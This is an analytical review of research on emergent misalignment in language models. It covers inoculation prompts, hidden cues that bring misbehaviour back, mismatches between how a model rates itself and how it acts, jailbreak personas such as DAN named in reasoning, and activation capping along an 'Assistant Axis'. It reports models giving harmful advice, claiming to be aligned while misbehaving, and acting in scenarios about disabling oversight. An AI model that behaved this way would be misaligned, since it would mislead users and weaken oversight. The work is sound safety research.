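On the persona selection model, the prompt *p* changes how strong each training example is as evidence about the Assistant's character. What counts is how much likelier a malicious character is than the ordinary Assistant to give the reply *y*:

R = P(*y* | malicious, *x*, *p*) / P(*y* | ordinary Assistant, *x*, *p*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the prompt a malicious character adds a security hole 50% of the time and the ordinary Assistant 1% of the time. Then R is 50, and each example is strong evidence of malice. If the prompt orders the Assistant to be evil and it complies 40% of the time, R falls to 1.25. The bad code is then only weak evidence about who wrote it, so training on it should do little to change the model's default character. The teaching control for insecure code works the same way.

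Under the strict Bayesian reading, however, even a ratio of 1.25 would compound over 6,000 examples into near-certainty of malice. In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of Wichers and colleagues' project suggests that the prompt avoids this by making the model behave *worse* than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen a "reward hacking persona". An assistant told to be evil might do something much worse than leave a security hole in some code, in which case leaving only the hole would be evidence against malice.

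Tan and colleagues describe the same idea in terms of training. A prompt that makes the bad answers less surprising leaves the model with less to learn from them. In one experiment, they first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish whenever its system prompt was "You are Bob." That prompt then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did. A matching prompt for "Alice", whom they had taught the model to associate with capital letters, worked less well. So a description can sometimes work through what the model has learned about a named character.

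Tan and colleagues' result for unpopular tastes is harder to explain this way, because it isn't obvious why a malicious assistant would be more likely to enjoy out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model treats even this data as showing bad intent, but they have no independent evidence that it does.

### Explanation or dependence on the prompt

A simpler explanation may be that the model learns the bad behavior in full, but only for prompts like the one it saw in training. Its default character would then look unchanged because the test leaves out that prompt. If so, any fixed prompt should have the same effect, whatever its content.

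Most control experiments are evidence against that. Tan and colleagues tested a prompt that was very similar to a working one but didn't mention errors in the code, and it failed to prevent emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" also did much worse than relevant ones.

But *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) reports several cases in which irrelevant prompts did work. When models were trained on insecure code, one irrelevant system prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment. Training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant." also reduced it significantly. The general prompt about malice didn't work in that experiment.

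Riché and Warncke also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of paraphrases. This removed all of the protection for models trained on insecure code and most of it for models trained on bad medical advice, though paraphrasing should make little difference if the prompt works through its meaning. The experiments used weaker models than GPT-4.1 and only one training run per result, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

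Dependence on the prompt can't be the full explanation either. If it were, removing the prompt should hide everything the model learned, but Tan and colleagues' models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, while their broad misalignment nearly disappeared. The 6.9-billion-parameter models also kept some protection when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. Both mechanisms probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the model and the data.

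### The "evil" direction in inoculated models

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of inoculated models in *Shifting the Gradient*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on openly cruel answers, such as advice to win someone over by gaslighting and isolating them. A judge scored the trained model's answers for evil from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary training and 31.6 when each training example included one of three prompts that elicited evil. Single random or neutral prompts left at least 95% of the trait.

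The evil prompts made the model assign higher probability to the cruel answers, as the persona account predicts. Its average prediction error fell from 3.70 to 3.36 per token, which makes each token about 40% more probable on average. Neutral prompts raised the error slightly. Inoculated training also raised the model's activations along the "evil" persona vector less than ordinary training did, by 2.2 compared with 5.7.

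A further test suggests that, despite this apparent evidence, the prompt does not protect the model by keeping this direction from rising. Grant and colleagues removed the part of the training signal that lay along the persona vector at every layer. The inoculated model's score hardly changed, at 1.1 compared with 1.2 in these shorter runs. Removing it from ordinary training made no difference either. This agrees with Nadaf's finding that blocking persona directions in the weight gradient did not prevent misalignment.

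The direction can still influence what a model learns. When Grant and colleagues forced the training signal to push toward "evil" on harmless data, the score rose to 97.7, although the answers became much less coherent. But inoculation evidently doesn't need to act through this direction. This result is consistent with the persona account, since a character may involve many directions, but researchers can't assume that a description affects training through the one direction they measure. The training answers in the inoculation test were openly evil, so it is also unclear whether the same holds for narrow bad data.

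### Misbehavior that returns in the right context

Tan and colleagues noticed that some prompts brought the misalignment back, including "You write secure code", even though the model had been inoculated with a sentence about malice. In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues showed that the problem is not limited to inoculation. They used the term "conditional misalignment" for broad misbehavior that appears only when a question contains cues from the training data.

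They also tested two other remedies, mixing harmless examples into the bad data and training on harmless examples afterwards. In both cases, the model looked repaired until they changed the wording or format of the questions.

| Training | Standard questions | With a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions | Fishing or the sea |
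| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chats | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | Answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | Near 0% | 0.41% | Answer as a Python string |

The last rate is low, so further training on good chats removes most of the problem, but the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same cue.

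Dubiński and colleagues used the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt as inoculation while training eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code. Misalignment came back even under innocent prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", at rates that varied by prompt and reached 31%. The same innocent prompts did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

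In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for what such prompts have in common. Their inoculated Qwen2.5-7B models, trained on five kinds of bad advice, gave 1.2% misaligned answers with no system prompt and 48.1% with the malicious one. Across many prompts, the misalignment rate correlated at 0.89 with how similar the model's activations were to those in inoculated training. The correlation with similarity of meaning, measured by a separate text model, was 0.67. A prompt can therefore put the model in much the same state as the malicious prompt does, even if the two texts aren't similar. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer that gave the highest correlation, which makes the result look stronger, and they didn't test for causation by intervening on the activations.

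In some cases the cue needs no meaning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes inoculating models with a token that users can't type. When the token had no learned meaning, the system prompt "z" was enough to bring the trait back in Qwen. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes training on clean examples under neutral, unrelated and contradictory prompts so that fewer prompts trigger the trait.

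### Inoculating against a villain's identity

Dubiński and colleagues also tried inoculation on the harmless biographical facts that had led GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's identity. During training they used the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which gives an innocent reason for the strange answers. They trained ten models and excluded one in which inoculation failed. All the questions below asked for the special answer format that brings out the identity.

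| Training and test | Gives its name as Hitler | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 31% | 11% |
| Inoculated, no system prompt | At most 1% in seven of the ten models | 6% |
| Inoculated, training prompt restored | Nearly 100% | 13% |

When its training prompt was restored, the inoculated model claimed to be Hitler more often than the model trained without inoculation. The prompts "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the identity back. Results varied between training runs. Under the first of these prompts, some models never gave the name, while others gave it up to 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt, which asked for answers a well-known 20th-century person might have given, suppressed the name in every run, and only prompts very close to it brought the name back.

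An instruction *against* unexpected characters can trigger one, which is strong evidence that models learn to depend on a prompt's wording as well as its meaning. In another experiment that supports this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers, with a prompt that told it to answer every other question truthfully and helpfully. When they restored this prompt, 21.6% of the model's answers to non-trivia questions were still misaligned.

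The rate was only 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the false answers itself, and similar or opposite prompts then caused no misalignment. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped, reducing DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the restored prompt from 6.3% to 3.1%. Both conditions are closer to Anthropic's reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own answers and reason before giving them. That may be why inoculation worked so well there.

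Safety training had a similar weakness when Anthropic used it as the remedy. After models had learned to cheat, safety training on chats removed their misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents.

### Whether the model absorbs the description

Hostile descriptions therefore do not always provoke hostility. An inoculated model misbehaves when given the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" at test time, but pairing that prompt with bad examples in training reduces later misbehavior. Because the prompt accounts for the bad examples, the model can treat them as what it does under that prompt. Hostility would be more likely to spread if the model learned the description as a fact about itself that holds under every prompt.

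Inoculation gives a model little reason to learn that it is malicious. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 only on the replies, so it never practiced calling itself malicious, whereas in the experiments on consciousness and the meaning of "I", the assistant made the claims in its own replies. Grant and colleagues also trained on the prompts, and inoculation still worked. But those prompts were part of the user's message, so the model was learning to predict that a user would ask for evil rather than to call itself evil.

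These experiments also don't show what a hostile description does when there is no bad behavior for it to explain. Wichers and colleagues came closest when they put their inoculation prompts in front of good examples. The models learned the intended skills about as well as usual, though one became worse at following instructions. But those prompts were about particular tasks, not the model's character. The success of inoculation is no evidence that web text about dangerous AI is harmless, because that text also comes without examples of the model's own misconduct, and a developer can't remove it at test time like a prompt.

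Researchers could separate the two effects by training a model on good or bad answers and placing the same sentence calling the model malicious in either the system prompt or the assistant's replies. If the distinction is right, the sentence should protect the model when it is in the prompt and the answers are bad, and do the most harm when the assistant says it about itself.

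## Comparing what models say about themselves with what they do

If one persona controls both how a model describes itself and how it behaves, the two should change together. A model that turns malicious should start describing itself as malicious, and stop once its behavior recovers. Some experiments show this pattern, but in others, models behave badly while describing themselves as aligned.

### Self-ratings before and after misalignment

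The best evidence that models' self-descriptions and behavior change together comes from Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to realign each model with correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they scored the worst of ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts.

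The models also rated themselves in four formats. In the least direct format, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait such as "harmless" or "harmful". All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| The same, after repair | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
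| The same, after repair | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models averaged 0.07 for harmfulness. Self-rated misalignment, combined across six scales including good versus evil and honest versus dishonest, rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after bad training and fell to 0.19 after repair. Across all 15 models, harmfulness and self-rated misalignment correlated at 0.79.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because any measure that rises after bad training and falls after repair would correlate with harmfulness across these models. A model answering at random would also score about 0.5, so an average of 0.53 could partly reflect confusion. Confusion is a weaker explanation for the largest trivia model, whose ratings ranged from 0.56 for "evil" to 0.89 for "unhelpful".

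The repaired trivia models show that self-ratings can mislead. Their self-rated harmfulness fell to 0.14 while their answers still scored 0.43, mainly because the two smaller models' behavior recovered much less than their self-ratings did.

Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to call itself misaligned without any access to its own internal states. This hardly affects the idea of a shared persona, since a model playing a malicious character could call itself malicious just because the character would say so.

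### Characters named in reasoning

Models that reason in writing sometimes name the character they are playing. The original o3-mini often refers to its role as ChatGPT in its reasoning. After Wang and colleagues rewarded it for writing insecure code or giving wrong advice, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, an "edgy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN" there instead. AntiGPT and DAN ("Do Anything Now") are characters from well-known jailbreaks.

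Wang and colleagues counted such cases by having another copy of o3-mini check each piece of reasoning for any persona other than ChatGPT. Such personas appeared on substantially more prompts in the reasoning of models rewarded for wrong advice than in that of models rewarded for correct advice. The count doesn't separate malicious from harmless personas, but the examples suggest many were malicious. The names came from the model itself, since the reward scored only the answers.

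The names AntiGPT and DAN also suggest that the fine-tuned model was playing a role rather than that its view of itself had changed. It may have been reasoning as though a user had asked it to play one of these characters. Because the reasoning comes before the answer, naming the character might help cause the bad answer. Researchers could test this by deleting the sentence that names the character and letting the model continue from there.

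### Coherent and inverted personas

Weckauff and colleagues tested whether self-description and behavior agree across different kinds of bad training data. Besides the insecure-code version of Qwen 2.5 32B, they trained versions on risky financial advice, bad medical advice, extreme-sports advice, and bad legal and computer-security advice. They then gave all six the same tests:

- **Harmfulness:** the model answered 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics, ten times each.
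- **Self-rating:** it placed itself between aligned and misaligned, in the four formats that Vaugrante and colleagues used.
- **Choice of description:** it read 150 pairs of descriptions, one of a cautious AI and one of a harmful AI, and chose which it resembled.
- **Recognition:** it saw its own answer next to one of opposite harmfulness, written by the original Qwen, and chose which it was more likely to give.

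The models trained on financial, medical and sports advice gave at least one harmful answer on 87% to 93% of the questions and chose the harmful AI's description 96% to 100% of the time. Weckauff and colleagues call these coherent personas. The other three models always chose the aligned AI's description, even though the security model gave at least one harmful answer on 97% of the questions and the legal model on 92%. They call these inverted personas. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split.

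| Training data | Qwen chose the harmful AI | Llama chose the harmful AI | Llama recognized its own harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 96–100% | 95% | 90% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 96–100% | 81% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 96–100% | 76% | 67% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 1% | 25% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 14% | 41% |

In the recognition test, Qwen trained on financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was harmful, but did no better than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 14% of the time when it was harmful and 97% when it was harmless. Each choice paired a harmful answer with a harmless one, so a model could produce either pattern by consistently picking the harmful or the harmless option. The test therefore measures which kind of answer a model attributes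 to itself, much as the choice of description does, and provides little evidence about whether it recognizes its own writing.

The split is probably less absolute than the 0% and 100% figures make it look. Each model judged every pair of descriptions ten times, and Weckauff and colleagues kept the majority choice. A model that chose the harmful AI in 30% of individual runs would choose it in a majority of the ten runs only about 5% of the time. The self-ratings are less extreme. The inverted models rated themselves 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. Those ratings are close to the 0.36 from GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code, so the two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions.

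Weckauff and colleagues don't know which property of the data produces an inverted persona. They suggest that some datasets strengthen harmful traits without strengthening the traits that shape self-description. A deceptive character could also explain the result, because an assistant that slips security holes into a user's code would probably claim to be aligned. In that case, one persona would still produce both the claim and the behavior. But training on bad medical advice, which also misleads the user, produced a coherent persona. A skilled deceptive character would also keep its self-rating near 0.04.

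Models can also misjudge how harmful their answers are. When Weckauff and colleagues asked six models to predict how harmful a judge would find their answers, all six guessed too high for harmless answers and too low for harmful ones, even when they could see the answer. Guessing near the middle of the scale would produce the same errors, so they aren't clear evidence of a distorted persona. But they do mean that when a model rates its own harmfulness as low, the rating may be a mistake rather than a lie.

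### Nearly perpendicular directions

Weckauff and colleagues also looked for a shared direction inside each model. Using activations averaged over each answer, they calculated two directions and scaled each to length one:

**d**ₕ ∝ average over harmful answers − average over harmless answers

**d**ₛ ∝ average over self-ratings as misaligned − average over self-ratings as aligned

In every model, **d**ₕ and **d**ₛ were nearly perpendicular, so moving the activations along one barely changes the measurement along the other. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular. Classifiers trained to detect harmful answers couldn't reliably detect when a model rated itself as misaligned, and classifiers trained to detect those self-ratings couldn't reliably detect harmful answers.

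To see why this counts against a single route, suppose that one persona direction **p** contributes to both:

**d**ₕ = a**p** + **u**  and  **d**ₛ = b**p** + **w**

The cosine between **d**ₕ and **d**ₛ is *ab* if the remainders **u** and **w** are perpendicular to **p** and to each other. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the cosine is 0.25, which should be easy to detect. A cosine near zero means that **p** makes up very little of at least one direction, or only a modest part of both, as when *a* and *b* are both 0.2 and the cosine is 0.04. **p** could still matter in that case, since Arditi and Chen's features also made up only a small part of the shift caused by fine-tuning.

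The calculation would also miss any increase in a persona direction that fine-tuning caused equally in all of the model's answers, harmful or not. Both directions come from comparing answers within one fine-tuned model, so the subtraction would remove such an increase. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original on both tasks would reveal it.

The self-rating direction may also partly represent the form of the answer. Many self-ratings are a single word or number, and some differ only in their language. Classifiers could separate the two kinds of self-rating almost perfectly from the eighth layer on, whereas they detected harmful answers best in the middle layers. A direction for "the answer is the word *misaligned*" would be perpendicular to the direction for harmful advice whether or not the same persona produced both the self-rating and the advice.

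Perpendicular directions don't rule out a causal link either. Later layers combine information from many directions, so a change along **d**ₛ at one layer could cause a change along **d**ₕ at a later one. The model's words also become part of its input, so once it has written that it is AntiGPT, that text can affect the rest of its answer through any direction.

Intervening on directions is more informative here than measuring the angles between them. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that the directions that change what models report about their risk-taking are largely separate from those that change the risks they take. Directions built from descriptions of a trait changed self-report but almost never behavior. These results are some of the most direct evidence against the proposed route, although they concern risk-taking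 rather than malice. However, Nadaf also built directions from descriptions, and adding them did make a model give harmful answers.

A single steering vector optimized to produce a narrow habit can be enough to make a model describe that habit accurately. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, optimized a steering vector to make a model more likely to produce examples from its training set. With the vector for insecure code, a Qwen coding model described its own code as insecure in 87% of answers, compared with 85% after fine-tuning.

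But the vectors for insecure code and risky choices were nearly perpendicular to each other, and neither had much effect on self-descriptions in the other's domain. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models adopt context-specific "self-aware personas". This may help explain the inverted models, since a model can represent that its code is insecure without representing itself as a bad AI.

### Models with an unstable identity

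Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, argue that bad training breaks down the Assistant's character instead of replacing it with a coherent villain. They trained GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and ByteDance's open model Seed-OSS-36B on several kinds of bad data, then asked each "Who are you?" 100 times. Most gave many different answers and often failed to name themselves or their developer correctly. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code identified itself correctly unless the prompt asked for a Python string.

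All but one of the fine-tuned models also fell to about chance at picking their own summary of a news article from a pair. This contradicts the coherent personas less directly than it may seem, because Qwen trained on financial or medical advice can be inconsistent about its name and still consistently choose the harmful AI as the one it resembles.

Tagade and colleagues tested whether a confused identity contributes to misalignment by training models to pick out their own summaries using random labels. This training made Qwen and Seed more misaligned, whether it came before or after the bad data. They don't report a control with random labels on a task unrelated to identity, so learning to give arbitrary answers might itself have caused some of the misalignment.

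In one experiment, researchers asked a misaligned GPT-4.1 about its own nature and trained the original GPT-4.1 on its answers. The new model became slightly more misaligned overall than the model that had written the answers. Most of the increase was in scenarios about disabling oversight or framing a colleague, and the new model was less misaligned on ordinary questions. Training on the original model's self-descriptions had no similar effect.

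This shows that training on a misaligned model's self-descriptions can change behavior, but their content may not be the cause. Models can pick up traits from another model's output through statistical patterns unrelated to its meaning. Tagade and colleagues note that this effect, called subliminal learning, might explain the result. Training on the same misaligned model's answers about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would show how much the self-descriptive content contributes.

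### The order of consciousness training

Weckauff and colleagues changed self-description directly by training models on the 600 examples of claiming to be conscious from Chua and colleagues. They used only the three kinds of data that produce coherent personas, and trained on the consciousness examples either before or after the bad advice.

When the consciousness examples came last, both harmful answers and self-rated misalignment fell. When the same examples came first, self-rated misalignment rose above the level caused by bad advice alone, but the rate of harmful answers hardly changed.

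The improvement in the first case doesn't depend on claiming to be conscious, since examples in which the assistant *denied* consciousness reduced harmful answers by a similar amount when they came last. A third set, in which it claimed to be self-aware, did not have this effect, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that both the claims and the denials present the speaker as an AI reflecting on its nature, which may strengthen the ordinary Assistant persona. They trained with a single random seed, so small differences between these conditions may not replicate.

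### Generic self-knowledge

A self-description may also have little to do with the particular model giving it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often nine models did things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected or break a policy while using tools. They tested three of the models both with and without reasoning. Each model predicted how its own rate of each behavior would vary across situations. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with what the models did.

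| Basis for predicting a model's behavior | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Its prediction about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its prediction about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

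Asking a model about itself was no more informative than asking it about AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, perhaps learned from text about such assistants, and apply it to themselves. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviors, models predicted rates about 15 points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. The most advanced models did not do detectably better on the tasks that allowed a comparison, though the results don't rule out a small improvement.

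Even when a model describes an action accurately, the description may not determine whether it takes that action. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), most of the models tested went ahead with attacks that they said, when asked, would harm real people.

These results don't directly contradict Vaugrante and colleagues. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model can tell which situations bring out its bad behavior, whereas GPT-4.1's self-ratings changed when training changed the whole model. A fixed, generic description of AI assistants would not have changed. But bad training might also change what a model reports about AI in general, and its self-rating could change as a result. Researchers could test this by having the misaligned models rate both themselves and a typical AI assistant. If both ratings rose equally, the self-rating would be poor evidence that the model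 had taken on a malicious character of its own.

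## Testing whether a threatening description acts through a persona direction

No study appears to have told a model that it is dangerous, measured a persona direction, and then blocked that direction to see whether the model's behavior changed back. I base this on preprints, where most of this research appears first. Some studies have done parts of the experiment. Hao and Ho changed how models describe themselves and recorded the models' choices. Nadaf blocked persona directions, but in a model that had learned to give bad financial advice. In the closest match, the prompt gives the model a role to play, and the direction measures how far the model has moved from its usual assistant character.

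### How the Assistant Axis is built

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, started with a list of 275 roles, from editor and gamer to demon and ghost. They used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers. A judge model separated the answers that fully played the role from those in which the model still called itself an AI or ignored the role. Averaging the residual stream over the tokens of the fully role-playing answers gave one vector per role. The models also answered the same questions as themselves, and the axis is the difference:

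**v** = average activations as the default Assistant − average of the role vectors

A high value of **h**·**v** means that the model is close to its usual Assistant character. Closeness to the Assistant seems to be an important difference between roles inside the models. Lu and colleagues found that the direction along which the role vectors varied most had a cosine of more than 0.71 with the axis at the middle layer of every model. Consultants and reviewers were near the Assistant's end of that direction, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were near the other.

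Part of the axis also seems to exist before a model is trained to be the Assistant. Steering two base models toward the Assistant end of the axis made them more likely to complete "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would.

Angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant on the axis, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers, so distance along the axis doesn't measure malice. A threatening description could therefore move a model a long way along the axis without making it dangerous, if the model moved toward a harmless character.

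### Conversations about the model's own nature

Lu and colleagues had other models act as users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind. All three models stayed close to the Assistant when the user wanted help with code or writing. They drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions of AI. The user messages that led to the most drift included demands that the model reflect on its own processes or describe its experience, requests for a particular literary voice, and confessions of distress.

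Conversations about a model's own nature can therefore change its position on a persona direction, which must happen if self-description affects behavior through that direction. But the simulated users also pressed the models to drop their usual manner, and one complained that the model was "still hedging". The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of this pressure, and it wasn't designed to test what happens when someone calls the model dangerous.

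The drift may also be short-lived. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. In one conversation, Qwen began in the role of a broker who trades on inside information, and ordinary how-to questions gradually brought it back to the Assistant's range. The effect of a description at the start of a long conversation could fade in the same way, so an experiment should measure it at several points in the conversation.

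### What limiting the drift does

Lu and colleagues tested whether drift is associated with harmful behavior by giving Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then asking a harmful question in the next turn. The second answer was harmful more often when the first was farther from the Assistant persona, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52.

They then prevented the drift with a method they call activation capping:

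**h** ← **h** − **v** · min(**h**·**v** − τ, 0)

If **h**·**v** is at least τ, nothing changes. If τ is 5 and **h**·**v** is 3, the formula adds 2**v** to **h**, raising **h**·**v** to 5. Lu and colleagues applied this capping at every token in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On jailbreaks that assign a character, such as an eco-extremist who promotes violence, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence did not fall overall.

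Capping is close to a mediation test because it keeps the description but blocks movement along the persona direction. Across the three models, the role-prompt jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for similar questions without a jailbreak. The role prompts therefore caused nearly all the harm, and capping removed more than half of it.

This doesn't show that 60% of the effect passes through the axis. Lu and colleagues set τ near the average for the Assistant's answers, so capping also raises many ordinary answers that fall below that average. They also chose the layers and the threshold partly by how well each combination reduced harmful answers. Making a model more like the Assistant could also suppress harm that arose in some other way, as OpenAI's assistant persona feature did in misaligned versions of GPT-4o.

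*Social Priors* trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents about the people who use AI, and all the copies moved away from the Assistant along Lu and colleagues' axis. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users moved farthest and became the least trusting. But capping its movement left its beliefs about users unchanged and barely affected how much money it sent to others in a trust game. So a text can change both a model's position on the axis and its behavior without one causing the other.

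The same experimenters trained another copy on the documents about misaligned AI from *Alignment Pretraining*. They put it in a simulated fishing village with four ordinary agents, where all the agents must limit their catch to keep the lake stocked. Only 5 of these 15 groups lasted the full 12 months, while all five groups of ordinary agents did, as did 14 of 15 groups that included a copy trained on documents about helpful users. Text about misaligned AI evidently changed behavior, but the capping results come from the copies trained on text about users. Capping the misaligned-AI copy in the same simulation would come close to the missing experiment.

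### Four descriptions to compare

The full test would put one of several short texts in a model's prompt. The wordings below are only illustrations.

| Text in the prompt | Example | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| A threat about the model | "You are a potential danger to people." | — |
| The same words about another AI | "Orion is a potential danger to people." | The topic of danger |
| A neutral text of equal length | "You are a language model with many users." | Having any description at all |
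| Safeguards without a threat | "People review your answers before using them." | Being watched |

The sentence about Orion is the most important control, because it shows whether the effect depends on who the description is about. Each text would need several paraphrases, since small changes in wording have made a large difference in experiments with inoculation prompts.

The experimenter should choose the direction before seeing any results and shouldn't derive it from threatening and reassuring descriptions. *Many Are My Names* (2026), for example, measures shifts between the Assistant and role-play along a direction built from a separate, fixed set of neutral prompts, and uses that direction only as a measuring scale. The Assistant Axis and Nadaf's directions for a reckless writer are both reasonable candidates. In Nadaf's model, the reckless directions had an average cosine of 0.565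 with the assistant direction, so testing one would partly test the other.

The experiment then has four steps:

1. The model answers questions unrelated to danger, with no description in the prompt.
2. It reads those same answers behind each description, as in Nadaf's extraction, while the experimenter records **h**·**v**.
3. It writes its own answers under each description, and a judge scores them.
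4. It writes answers again while the experimenter holds the direction at the level it had without a description.

Holding the direction fixed means replacing **h** with **h** + (m₀ − **h**·**v**)**v**, where m₀ is the value of **h**·**v** without a description. When the model reads a fixed answer, m₀ can be the exact value at the matching token in the run without the description. When the model writes freely, there is no matching token, so m₀ has to be an average. Using an average removes the direction's normal variation between tokens, so the experimenter should apply the same procedure with no description in the prompt and check that behavior stays the same.

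Later layers can also restore what an intervention removes at an earlier layer. Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap activations at several layers at once to get a useful effect.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports a similar procedure on a different problem. The experimenters added a steering direction at one point in a model, recorded how this shifted the residual stream at later layers, and then subtracted the shift at one of those layers. Wherever they did this in the middle layers, it removed essentially all of the steering's effect on the model's preference for correct answers over suggested ones. This shows that the subtraction works in practice. But they subtracted the entire shift, which in this type of network leaves the steering almost no other way to affect later layers. Blocking a persona direction removes only one of thousands of dimensions,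 so it could easily leave most of an effect in place.

### Total, direct and mediated effects

Write Y(*d*, *m*) for the misalignment rate. The description *d* is 1 if the prompt contains the threat and 0 if it doesn't. The level *m* is 1 if the direction is where the threat puts it and 0 if it is where it would be without the threat. Then:

Total effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

Direct effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

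Mediated effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

The direct and mediated effects add up to the total, because Y(1, 0) cancels out. *MediPFN* (2026), a paper on statistical methods for mediation, gives the same decomposition under the usual names of natural direct and natural indirect effects. In medicine or economics, nobody can observe Y(1, 0), because a person who receives a treatment can't also have the internal state of someone who didn't, so researchers estimate it using assumptions. In a language model, an experimenter can set the internal state directly.

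The numbers in this example are invented:

| Threat in the prompt | Level of the direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No | Without the threat | 2% |
| Yes | With the threat | 10% |
| Yes | Held at the level without the threat | 4% |
| No | Raised to the level with the threat | 3% |

The threatening description adds 8 percentage points in total, but only 2 when the direction is held fixed. The other 6 depend on the direction, so the mediated share is 6/8, or 75%.

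The last row complicates this result. Raising the direction without the threat adds only 1 point, so the direction can't produce the 6 points by itself. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain the difference as an interaction between the component an experimenter changes and the rest of the model:

Interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0)

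Here it is 10 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 5 points. Of the 6 points of mediated effect, 1 comes from the direction alone and 5 require both the direction and the threat. Most of the effect therefore needs the direction, but raising the direction without the threat is not enough to cause it.

Interactions like this can be large in real models. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied how the small model GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right person's name. When they inserted one attention head's normal output into a run on an altered prompt, the model's preference for the right name rose by 2.575. When they removed that output from a normal run, the preference fell by only 0.294. If a persona direction behaved like this, blocking it would make it seem unimportant. The two methods ranked heads almost identically when the two prompts differed by a single word, but the rankings agreed much less when the prompts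 were less alike. This is a reason to keep the four descriptions as similar as possible.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found that adding a direction raised the judged evilness of a model's answers from 3.14 to 4.9 when the prompt told the model to be evil. With the ordinary Assistant, evilness stayed at the bottom of the scale, at 1.02, however strongly the experimenters steered. The direction seems to amplify whichever persona is active. In the test proposed here, such a direction could account for much of a threat's effect and still have no effect in the last row of the table.

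The experiment would also have to be fairly large. With 400 independent answers in each condition, the 95% interval around the mediated effect of 6 points would run from about 2.5 to 9.5 points. Answers to the same question tend to be alike, so the actual interval would be wider.

### Results that could mislead

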